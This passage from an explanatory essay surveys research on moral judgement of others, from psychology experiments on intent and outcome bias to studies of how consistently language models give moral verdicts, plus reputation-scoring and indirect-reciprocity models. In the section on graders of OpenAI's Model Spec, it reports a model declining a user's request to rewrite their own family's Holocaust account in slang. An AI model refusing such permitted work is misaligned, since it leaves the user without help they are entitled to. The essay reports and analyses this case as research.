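| How wrong? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Two judges could therefore seem to disagree about an accident when one is deciding whether it was wrong and the other is deciding who should be punished for it. People's judgments also depended more on what someone believed than on what they wanted. Cushman finds this intuitive, because it is wrong to feed a guest a cake you believe is poisonous even if you don't want to hurt anyone.

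The percentages describe the average ratings of each story, so they don't show how much individual judges differed. They also depend on the stories. Outcomes might have explained more if the partner had died in some stories and been unharmed in others.

More strangely, people in the third experiment blamed an agent less for a failed attempt at harm when the victim was then hurt by something else than when nobody was hurt, though the agent had done the same thing with the same intention. For example, Jenny tries to burn her partner, who lets go in time but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned. Cushman suggests that people judge in two ways at once, by looking for whoever caused a harm and by considering what the agent had in mind. When something else burns the partner, people see that Jenny didn't cause the burn and blame her less. When nobody is burned, they have no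 harm to trace, so they judge her mainly by her intention. If that is right, how much an agent is blamed can depend on an event it had nothing to do with, even when the judge knows exactly what it intended.

### Knowing how things turned out

A judge often knows how a decision turned out, which the agent couldn't have known when making it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

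It is sometimes reasonable to take outcomes into account. If we don't know what the physician knew, the patient's death is some evidence that he missed a warning. Baron and Hershey tried to rule this out by telling participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In another experiment, they used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Forty people rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30, and the average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

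Outcomes influenced even people who said outcomes shouldn't count. In a fourth experiment, with 29 participants, Baron and Hershey analysed ratings of decisions only from those who said this. They still rated decisions with good outcomes 2.9 points higher on the 60-point scale. The effect was small, but it shows that these judges didn't meet their own standard. Cushman's participants may not have made this mistake, because someone can sincerely believe that people who cause harm should be punished more.

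The bias also affected whom people trusted. In the last experiment, 111 students considered letting another student gamble on their behalf. A red card would win $20 for each of them, and a black card nothing. The other student could draw from an ordinary deck, which was half red, or a mystery deck with an unknown mix of colors. In one version, the other student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, but not after a red one.

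| Result of both draws | More willing to let the student decide | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Lost | 3 | 12 | 14 |

People became more willing to rely on the student who had made the worse choice but had been lucky. An agent that chooses partners this way will sometimes reject the better partner.

The original medical experiment had a very small sample of 20 people. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people in a preregistered study, meaning they committed to their plan before collecting data. Unlike in the original, no one rated both versions of a case, and they found the bias again.

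### Misreading an agent and discounting its excuse

In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review many experiments in which people seem to neglect an agent's intentions. In some, participants make their judgments while distracted by a second task. They condemn accidents more harshly than undistracted people do, and misreading the agent can't explain this, because they can still tell whether a harm was accidental.

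Young children often judge people by outcomes, even when they understand that someone meant no harm. But they are harsher when the person was careless, so they may think people have a duty to take care. If so, they are considering the person's state of mind, but focusing on carelessness rather than intent. An adult who calls this a failure would then be disagreeing with them about ethics.

People can discount the excuses of those on the other political side and misread their intentions. According to Kupfer and colleagues, Americans in a 2019 study by Monroe and Malle were told that a wrongdoer had acted by accident or for a good reason. Strong partisans reduced their blame less when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. In a 2024 study by Staples and Plaks, participants had identical information about members of their own group and of another political or racial group, but they attributed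 more intention to the other group's members and blamed them more.

Moral disapproval can cause such misreadings. In Joshua Knobe's experiments, people said that an agent had intentionally caused a side effect if it harmed the environment, but not if it helped. Mark Alicke described a driver who has an accident while speeding home to hide something. People thought he was more reckless or selfish if he was hiding cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present.

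People might reasonably suspect that a man with cocaine to hide takes more risks in general. Still, these results pose a problem for the formal model of judgement, in which Robin Hood can adopt Little John's beliefs while keeping his own morals. If Robin Hood's morals influence which beliefs he attributes to Little John, he may think he has adopted Little John's view of the situation when he has partly invented it.

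### Societies that weigh intentions differently

People in many societies take intentions into account, but work by Barrett and colleagues (2016) that included small-scale societies suggests that how much weight they give them varies. One explanation could be that some people pay little attention to what others are thinking. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) examines this possibility in Madagascar, where people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. Punishment can fall on innocent people, and the whole community must repair the damage.

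Astuti and Bloch found that people there understand the difference between deliberate and accidental wrongdoing, including incest. These people consider both whether the couple is to blame and what such an act does to society. An outsider who heard only their answer to the second question could easily conclude that they had disregarded the couple's ignorance.

Leniency can also be misleading. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn an act less if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. Someone who is tolerant of a distant stranger may therefore just be less concerned about events that don't affect them, and may not have considered the stranger's reasons.

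### Guessing what another group values

In the experiments with Grace and Jenny, participants were told what the agent believed and wanted. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) tested how well people could guess another group's values. They gave 2,212 Americans a questionnaire about five moral concerns: preventing harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. People answered parts of it as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative, and the researchers compared the guesses with the real answers.

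The guesses were right about the direction of every difference. Liberals did care more about harm and fairness, and conservatives about the other three. But participants greatly exaggerated the differences. The paper gives the average gap as 1.41 points in the guesses and 0.57 in reality, on six-point scales. (The ten differences in its own table average about 1.34 and 0.68, so the guessed gap was somewhere between two and two and a half times too large.)

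People may have taken "typical" to mean an especially committed member of the group. That wouldn't explain the whole error, because even the real gap of 0.98 between people who called themselves strongly liberal and strongly conservative was smaller than people guessed.

Hostility to the other side can't fully explain these misjudgments either. Liberals underestimated conservatives' concern about harm and fairness the most, by an average of 0.98 standard deviations, but conservatives also underestimated their own side's concern, by 0.34. Liberals were the least accurate about both groups. This difference between the two sides is less certain than the finding that people exaggerate overall, because the participants were visitors to a research website and included 1,174 liberals but only 500 conservatives. Graham and colleagues suggest that conservatives who live among liberals may understand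 them unusually well.

A judge who knows that its guesses are unreliable might do better to assume that the other agent shares its values. The paper's averages make it possible to check this for a liberal judging conservatives. The questionnaire has two parts, one about which considerations are relevant to right and wrong and one about agreement with moral statements. These are four of its ten scales:

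| Scale | Liberals' own answers | Conservatives' real answers | Guesses about a typical conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of harm | 4.00 | 3.43 | 2.46 |
| Relevance of authority | 2.44 | 2.88 | 3.41 |
| Statements about authority | 2.39 | 3.58 | 4.08 |
| Statements about purity | 1.63 | 3.04 | 3.74 |

Liberals' own answers are closer to conservatives' answers than the guesses are on the first two scales, but the guesses are closer on the last two. Across all ten scales, each is closer on five. The guesses in the table come from everyone in the study, and liberals exaggerated more than the others did, so liberals' guesses alone would probably be less accurate.

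This study shows that trying to adopt another agent's values can take a judge further from them. A liberal trying to be fair to a conservative by judging him according to what she imagined he cared about could assume he was almost indifferent to a harm that troubled him nearly as much as it troubled her. The study doesn't show how often such wrong guesses lead to wrong verdicts, because nobody in it judged a particular person's conduct.

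## How reliably do language models judge the conduct of others?

A large language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, is trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It can give a moral verdict on any conduct described to it. Unlike the Robin Hood program, it has no separate lists of beliefs, moral rules and principles that anyone can inspect or exchange. Researchers therefore test it much as psychologists test people, by changing one part of a story and checking whether the verdict changes.

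### The same conduct, told differently

Many of these tests use posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from early 2025. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

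The models first judged every post three times. Another model then rewrote the posts. Some rewrites changed a trivial detail, such as the weather. Others changed the viewpoint, either by telling the story in the third person or by keeping the first person but dropping the forum's jargon.

| Model | Three verdicts on the same text differed | Trivial edit changed the verdict | New viewpoint changed the verdict |
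|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits mostly change verdicts no more than chance variation does. This is a little generous to the models, because the first column counts any disagreement among three verdicts, while an edited post had only one chance to differ. Even so, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict almost twice as often after a trivial edit as it did by chance. The effect of viewpoint is large however you measure it.

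Some sensitivity to viewpoint may be reasonable, since Robin Hood can learn something from how Little John himself describes his gift to Peter. But two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found that each kept the original's core conflict, so the change in viewpoint doesn't seem to justify changing about a quarter of the verdicts.

In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which often makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him, although he had treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions. This is an extreme case, since self-justification of this kind increased verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points overall.

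The verdicts also depended on how the models were asked. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into a separate set-up message changed 22.5%. These figures come from 100 posts, chosen so that each of the four ways of assigning blame was equally common in GPT-4.1's first round of verdicts. On the forum as a whole, the models blame the other party more than half the time, and those verdicts are the most stable. The sample therefore has a larger share of borderline cases than the forum does, so the instructions changed more verdicts than they would on ordinary posts.

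When the models received a post without instructions, they blamed the narrator alone in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when they had to give a verdict first. They tended to offer sympathy and practical advice instead. Part of the difference may come from how another model sorted the free-form answers into categories, since two people who sorted a sample agreed only 66.1% of the time.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering were not much steadier. Four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a larger sample of the same kind. All the models in this study date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

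### Foul smells and pleasant picnics

A judge can also react to something irrelevant to the case. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected emotional passages and pictures unrelated to the conduct being judged. The passages include a pleasant one about a picnic and an unpleasant one about a foul smell.

They put the passages in front of 500 questions about whether some everyday action is wrong. Unpleasant passages made Qwen3-4B, a small model, more likely to answer "It's wrong", by an average of more than 20 percentage points. GPT-4.1 showed no statistically significant change. The effects were smaller for longer stories from the Reddit forum, where the largest was an increase of about 7 percentage points in the probability that Gemma-3-4B would blame everyone.

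Other researchers often quote a more dramatic result from the study. For example, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites it as showing that irrelevant emotional context can shift moral judgements by more than 30%. That number comes from a test in which Llama-3.2-3B chose its own action, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, rather than judging someone else's conduct. The clearest evidence on judgements of others concerns three small models.

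Shaw and colleagues tried two remedies, again in the test where models choose their own actions. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and made the effect larger for some models. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one case, after reading about a roommate who didn't care about cleanliness, Qwen3-4B reasoned that the user might now be in a bad mood. The question was what the person should do, although this reasoning may fairly predict what an annoyed person would do.

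A judge should take some context into account. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sets out a test that adds details many people consider morally relevant, such as the harm that breaking a rule would prevent or the relationship between the people involved. A judge that ignored such details would give the same verdict each time, but that verdict would often be wrong.

### Which wrong is worse?

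Robin Hood's program applies the same ranking of principles to every case. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' choices fit any fixed ranking. They used short stories about seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked the models which of two stories described the worse wrong.

A ranking must be transitive. If a judge holds that physical harm is worse than unfairness, and that unfairness is worse than disloyalty, it must also hold that physical harm is worse than disloyalty. If it instead judges disloyalty to be worse than physical harm, its choices form a circle and no ranking can fit them. Testing for such circles doesn't require assuming that any particular ranking is correct.

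Five models each judged twelve sets of stories, covering six levels of severity with each pair of stories in both orders. When the researchers counted only the more probable answer for each pair, the choices fit a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. Seven kinds of wrong make 21 pairs, and random choices would fit a ranking in only about one in 400 sets. But only eight sets passed when the researchers required a probability of at least 90% for every preferred answer, and six of those were GPT-5.2's.

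The order of the stories had a large effect on the models' rankings. At each level of severity, the researchers compared a model's rankings under the two story orders. The ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, differed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst wrong to the second least bad when only the story order changed.

Averaging hides this problem. Suppose a model chooses the same answer with 95% probability in one order and 25% in the other. The average is 60%, which looks like a mild but steady preference. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a sensible ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

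The researchers measured the probability of each model's first word, before it could reason. A model that reasons first might be more consistent, though the Reddit study gives some reason to doubt this. People also show order effects in moral choices.

### Knowing what matters and weighing it

Zhu and Lazar think results like these have made researchers too pessimistic. They re-examine *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test for which experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require an answer to mention a certain person's interests. Models wrote open-ended analyses of the dilemmas, and another model checked which criteria each analysis met.

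An open-ended answer leaves out much of what its writer knows, so Zhu and Lazar asked the models to do what the philosophers had done and list the criteria that a good analysis should meet. They then measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models covered in 100 of the dilemmas.

| Model | Score for open-ended answers | Score for lists of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
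| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |

They also found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, so some of the apparent failures came from the marking scheme.

This is a good reply to the claim that models don't know which considerations matter, but it is much weaker evidence that their verdicts are reliable. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, yet its lists covered more than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the ability to write such lists hardly separates strong judges from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations and organising them into an answer are different tasks. The host with a killer at his door could list every reason for and against lying and still decide differently each time he was asked.

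### How much agreement is more than chance?

Two judges can disagree even if each always gives the same verdict on the same case. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of cases in which they give the same verdict, but this can be misleading because judges can agree often by chance. Suppose Robin Hood and Will Scarlet judge the same 100 gifts, and each approves 90 at random. They would still agree on about 82% of them, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

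Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two men actually agree on 91 gifts, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is halfway between the level of agreement expected by chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more judges.

Language models often disagree about everyday quarrels. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested seven models on more than 10,000 posts from a Reddit forum, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Research's review of such tests. In a 2026 study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, pairs of models agreed on between 63.4% and 77.3% of posts, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.62.

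Perhaps that is to be expected, because nobody told the models which moral standard to use. Giving every judge the same written code ought to help.

### Three graders and one written code

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how language models judge compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, a detailed public document that describes how the company's models should behave. They wrote requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and being honest, and collected answers from five OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five, each received the whole document and decided whether the answers complied with it.

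Claude flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini flagged 36.5%. The paper gives the raw agreement for each pair, and the other columns can be calculated from these rates.

| Graders | Agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 50.6% | 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 50.5% | 0.44 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 53.9% | 0.50 |

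Average agreement across all three is 72.25%. They flagged 40% of answers on average, so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.7225 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42, as Zhang and colleagues report.

Claude flagged the most answers, but extra strictness explains only part of the disagreement. Claude and o3 differed on 32.5% of answers. Given their overall flagging rates, Claude must have flagged about 22.5% that o3 accepted, and o3 about 10% that Claude accepted. Even if Claude's threshold were adjusted so that it flagged as many answers as o3, the two might still flag different ones.

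In one example, a parent asks for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provides one. The grader o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude was stricter and objected that leaving out well-established theories was inaccurate. In another example, someone asks a model to rewrite their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declines. Gemini accepted the refusal because it thought the rewrite would go against the user's own interests. Claude sided with the user, finding that the refusal broke the code, which lets users transform their own material.

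Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to ambiguity in the document, though the graders' own values might also contribute. In the same study, Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility in their own answers, while Gemini emphasised emotional depth and the OpenAI models emphasised efficiency. But the researchers didn't test whether a model's preferences predict how it grades others, and the two cases above don't suggest a simple pattern.

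Favouritism is another possible explanation, since o3 was grading its own company's models and sometimes itself. To avoid this risk, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded the model that had rewritten the Reddit posts from judging them. But in Zhang and colleagues' results, o3 was hardly more lenient than Gemini, which is not an OpenAI model. That counts against strong favouritism, though it doesn't rule out a weaker form.

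Disagreement on this scale can change a study's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues measured how often all five OpenAI models broke their own code when answering the same request. Among the requests that divided those models most, this happened in 9.7% of cases if a majority of graders had to object for an answer to count as a violation, and in 49.4% if one objection was enough.

Narrower questions may be easier to grade. For *MOREBENCH*, pairs of human experts judged whether an answer met one specific criterion at a time, and their kappa was 0.75. Models matched the experts less well. *MOREBENCH* reports each model's lowest F1 score across several categories. F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and its maximum is 100. GPT-5 did best with 77.5, but the researchers chose a model that scored 76.3 because grading the sample cost $1.91 with it and $156.12 with GPT-5.

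### Agreement with people

Models can agree with each other and still be wrong, since they may have learned the same mistakes from similar text. Researchers often use human opinion as the standard instead. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Russo, Nozza and colleagues, compared models' and people's judgements of 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The models reproduced the human judgements only where people largely agreed with each other.

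Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. According to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. A model might therefore overlook a less common value that Little John acted on, even if most of its verdicts matched public opinion.

Matching public opinion is also an incomplete test. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating moral reasoning in AI, separates whether models share people's values from whether they apply moral principles correctly in particular cases, and argues that existing tests mostly cover the first. This is close to the distinction between goodness and rightness knowledge. A model could share Robin Hood's belief that generosity is good and still misapply his rule about when a gift is right.

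### Judging by someone else's values

Unlike the stories about Grace and the white powder, none of these tests keeps the act the same while varying what the judged person believed, so they can't show whether a model would excuse Grace if she mistook poison for sugar. But some researchers have tested whether models can apply values other than their own.

*MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests models on long accounts of difficult decisions, each paired with a description of a character. The model must answer yes, no or ambiguous to whether an action is acceptable from that character's point of view. In one account, off-duty firefighters in Oregon cut down some trees, and their chief thought he was allowed to take some of the wood. An ethics commission reprimanded him. The model was asked whether punishing the chief is acceptable to a character who cares deeply about ethical conduct in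 public service but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes. The correct answer is "ambiguous", but Qwen3-4B answered yes. Its reasoning dealt with the duty to uphold ethical standards and gave too little weight to forgiveness.

The researchers adapted the English accounts to five other languages and their cultures. The Korean version, for example, replaced Amazon with a Korean technology company. Three small models had average F1 scores between 59 and 61. A model that guessed at random would score about 33 if the three answers were equally common. The three models scored 64 to 69 in English, Chinese and Spanish, but only 53 to 55 in Korean, Hindi and Malay. Extra training in applying moral theories raised the overall scores to between 63 and 65.

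A low score in Malay may reflect poor command of the language as much as a poor understanding of Malay values. Larger models might also do much better. The test is easier than most real judgements in one important way, because the description includes the character's values, which a judge in an open system would usually have to work out first.

Models may also find some moral outlooks easier to adopt than others. *MOREBENCH* includes 150 dilemmas in which a model must reason according to one of five moral theories. The paper reports that models favored Kant's ethics of duty and Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges each act by its effect on overall happiness, over Aristotle's virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement. A model might therefore judge Little John more fairly if he followed Kant than if he followed Aristotle, although the paper doesn't test how models judge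 particular people.

### Working out an unwritten rule

A newcomer to a group may have to learn many of its rules by watching others and noticing who gets into trouble. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial version of this problem. Two GPT-5-nano models answer hard exam questions and share their reasoning. A weaker model, Gemma-3 4B, joins them and can improve its answers by reading theirs. But the GPT-5-nano models follow a hidden rule, and they reply only "No response." to the newcomer if it breaks that rule.

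The 48 rules are deliberately silly, so that the newcomer can't have learned them in training. One is to write more than 400 words, and another is to replace "because" with the made-up word "brimble". The newcomer sometimes watches the insiders and sometimes takes part, but nobody tells it the rule.

When the newcomer had only a record of its last ten discussions, its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%, and it rarely followed the rule even when Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, handled this part of the task. The researchers then added components designed to infer the rule and edit the newcomer's messages to fit it. One compared messages that had received a reply with messages that hadn't. Another kept a running estimate of what each insider thought the rule was, a simple form of theory of mind. These components helped considerably, but the results varied with the type of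 rule and the model running them.

In another experiment, the only enforced rule was that a newcomer had to include a certain symbol to get a reply. The insiders also habitually used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", which newcomers could leave out. One component concluded that every message must contain all four. In general, the better a newcomer followed the enforced rule, the more of the unenforced habits it copied.

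The newcomer can't learn which of the four things matters by watching the insiders, because they always do all of them. Little John had the same problem when he tried to tell from Friar Tuck's honest conduct whether Tuck objected to all stealing or only to stealing from the poor. But this newcomer could have found out by leaving out "velmish" once and seeing whether it still got a reply. Copying everything is a sensible precaution when there is no penalty for it, so the researchers also tried penalising unnecessary copying, but the newcomers still copied unnecessarily. Components that took into account which messages had gone unanswered copied somewhat less.

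These rules are stranger than most moral rules. Models are trained on a great deal of text about theft and generosity, and people often explain why they object to something, so the Merry Men's rule against robbing the poor should be easier to learn. But when a group's rules are unfamiliar, a judge that learned them this way could condemn a member for leaving out "velmish" when nobody else in the group would mind.

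## What happens when a whole population judges by different standards?

A judge that meets the same agents every day doesn't have to rely on a single gift. It can keep a running score for each of them, which ANR's 2018 report calls an ethical image:

ethical image = total weight of the acts that conform to the judge's ethics / total weight of all the acts judged

An act conforms if the judge's procedure for single acts puts it in the set of rightful actions. Suppose a trader makes ten equally weighted trades. Robin Hood approves of eight, so he scores the trader 8/10 = 0.8. The Sheriff of Nottingham approves of three and scores him 0.3. In the program that accompanies the report, a score below 0.4 is "improper", a score from 0.4 up to 0.6 is "neutral", and anything higher is "congruent". The trader is congruent by Robin Hood's standard and improper by the Sheriff's, though both saw the same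 ten trades and counted correctly.

### From scores to trust

When another agent's score passes a threshold, the judge believes it can trust that agent. A judge can also keep separate "moral images" for separate sets of rules, so Robin Hood might trust a trader to be honest without trusting him to be generous.

These beliefs affect how the judge should behave. One of the report's examples is a rule that it is immoral to be dishonest with an agent you trust to be honest. If Robin Hood's score for the trader is wrong, he may also be wrong about how he should treat the trader.

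The weights and thresholds are partly moral choices. A forgiving judge gives recent acts more weight. If a trader makes five bad trades and then five good ones, equal weights give him 5/10 = 0.5, which is neutral. If the last five count double, he gets 10/15 = 0.67, which is congruent. A tolerant judge sets a low threshold until it has seen enough to be sure. The program used equal weights, and its designers admit they chose the cut-offs arbitrarily.

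A judge that has seen too little of an agent's behavior can ask other agents for their scores and give more weight to agents it thinks well of. But each score measures conformity to the scorer's own ethics. If the Sheriff tells Robin Hood that a trader is improper, Robin Hood learns that the trader often does things the Sheriff dislikes, and he might count that in the trader's favor.

### A market with three kinds of ethics

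The ETHICAA team tested this on a simulated stock market. *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017) describes a single market with six assets, in which the trading agents started with random portfolios and all received the full market information. Whenever two agents completed a trade, the others updated their scores for both of them.

The simulation had three groups of ethical traders, each with a different theory of the good. It also had "zero-intelligence" traders, which placed random orders to imitate the noise of a real market. Each of these could trade only the assets assigned to it.

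ANR's report tracks the scores that one ethical trader gave the others. Traders with the same ethics as the judge kept similar scores, and most of the rest moved slowly towards a value that reflected what they traded. Some random traders' scores stayed at exactly 0.0 or 1.0 throughout, because their assigned assets gave them no chance to do anything the judge would approve of, or no chance to do anything it would condemn.

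An agent with no ethics could therefore get a perfect score. This is a more extreme version of Little John's mistake of giving Friar Tuck 100% on a rule Tuck doesn't hold. Tuck at least has a related rule, whereas the random trader would have bought shares in anything. A judge could guard against this by also recording the agent's alternatives and leaving out acts where it had none.

The scores behave as the formula predicts, but the results don't show how reliable the judges were. The designers knew every trader's real ethics, so they could have counted how often a judge trusted a trader with different values, or how many trades the judge needed to tell the groups apart. They report no error rates, and they don't report whether judges who relied on these scores ended up with better partners.

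### When an opinion becomes a reason to act

The market results cover only the scores, but a bad opinion of someone usually changes how you treat them. Other people then see that treatment and judge you for it.

Biologists and economists study this as indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those in good standing and can expect help from third parties in return. In the usual model, a donor decides whether to help a recipient. If the donor helps, it loses c and the recipient gains a larger benefit b. Observers then judge whether the donor is good or bad.

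The four most common rules for judging donors all agree that helping a good recipient is good and refusing to help one is bad. They differ when the recipient is bad:

| Rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Pacheco, Santos and Chalub named stern judging in *Stern-Judging* (2006), where it beat the alternatives in simulations of competing groups. They liked that every encounter has exactly one good move and one bad one, so an agent can always repair its reputation in a single move. This isn't true of shunning, where a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whatever it does.

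In the Robin Hood example's terms, these rules are goodness knowledge, and the recipient's standing is part of the contextual knowledge. Two observers with the same rule can disagree about a donor only because they disagree about the recipient, as Robin Hood and Little John did over Peter. The models usually avoid this by assuming public assessment, in which all observers share the same opinion of each individual. Under private assessment, each observer keeps its own opinions.

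### How one mistake divides the band

Suppose that Robin Hood, Little John and Friar Tuck all use stern judging and all think well of each other. Then Little John misreads something Tuck did and decides that Tuck is bad. After that, nobody makes another mistake:

| What happens | Robin Hood's verdict | Little John's verdict | Friar Tuck's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little John refuses to help Tuck | Little John is bad | Little John is good | Little John is bad |
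| Robin Hood refuses to help Little John | Robin Hood is good | Robin Hood is bad | Robin Hood is good |
| Tuck helps Robin Hood | Tuck is good | Tuck is bad | Tuck is good |

Robin Hood thinks Tuck is good, so he condemns Little John for refusing to help Tuck. When Robin Hood then refuses to help Little John, Little John, who considers himself good, thinks this is unfair and condemns Robin Hood. When Tuck helps Robin Hood, Little John thinks one bad man is helping another.

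Little John now thinks badly of both friends, and they think badly of him, even though all three have followed the same moral rule perfectly. Unless there is another mistake, they will never be reconciled, because everything they do will confirm what each side already believes.

Simple standing gives the same verdicts for the first two events but not the third. Under that rule, any treatment of a bad recipient is good, so Little John approves of Tuck for helping Robin Hood. He will help Tuck the next time they meet, and his friends will think well of him again.

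### Private opinions and noise

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested how such mistakes affect larger populations. Ohtsuki and Iwasa had earlier identified eight rules, the "leading eight", that keep everyone cooperating when opinions are public. Two of them are stern judging and simple standing, and the other six also take the donor's previous standing into account.

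In each simulation, 30 agents followed one of these rules, 30 always helped and 30 never did. Each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing a given interaction, and anyone who learned what the donor had done had a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse.

After two million interactions, the agents that used stern judging were assigning good and bad reputations at random. They rated half the agents that never helped anyone as good. Agents using simple standing did better, but still rated 31% of the agents that never helped as good. Simple standing counts refusing to help a bad recipient as good, so two agents that never help can improve their reputations by refusing each other.

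Hilbe and colleagues then let 50 agents copy whichever strategies earned the most, in a game where helping gave the recipient five times what the donor gave up. Populations that could use stern judging or simple standing spent more than 99% of the time with nobody helping. Only one of the eight rules, consistent standing, did well, and agents used it 89% of the time. It differs from stern judging in that a bad donor should help a bad recipient.

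Even consistent standing didn't restore full cooperation. When Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the chance of being seen, agents rarely helped more than about 65% of the time. Agents using this rule always recover from a single disagreement, but recovery can take so long that new mistakes happen first.

These agents never talk to each other, which makes the test severe, because real people gossip and this can bring their opinions back together. The result is still surprising, because the judges in each simulation shared one moral rule and differed only in what they thought they had seen.

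Private assessment is also difficult to analyse mathematically, since an agent no longer has one reputation. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, describe an agent's standing by the proportion of the population that thinks it is good. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) calls the survival of cooperation under these conditions a major open problem, and offers what its authors believe is the first systematic mathematical study of which strategies are stable. More is known about public assessment, where everyone shares the same assessments. For that case, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, characterise all the stable norms when agents make errors.

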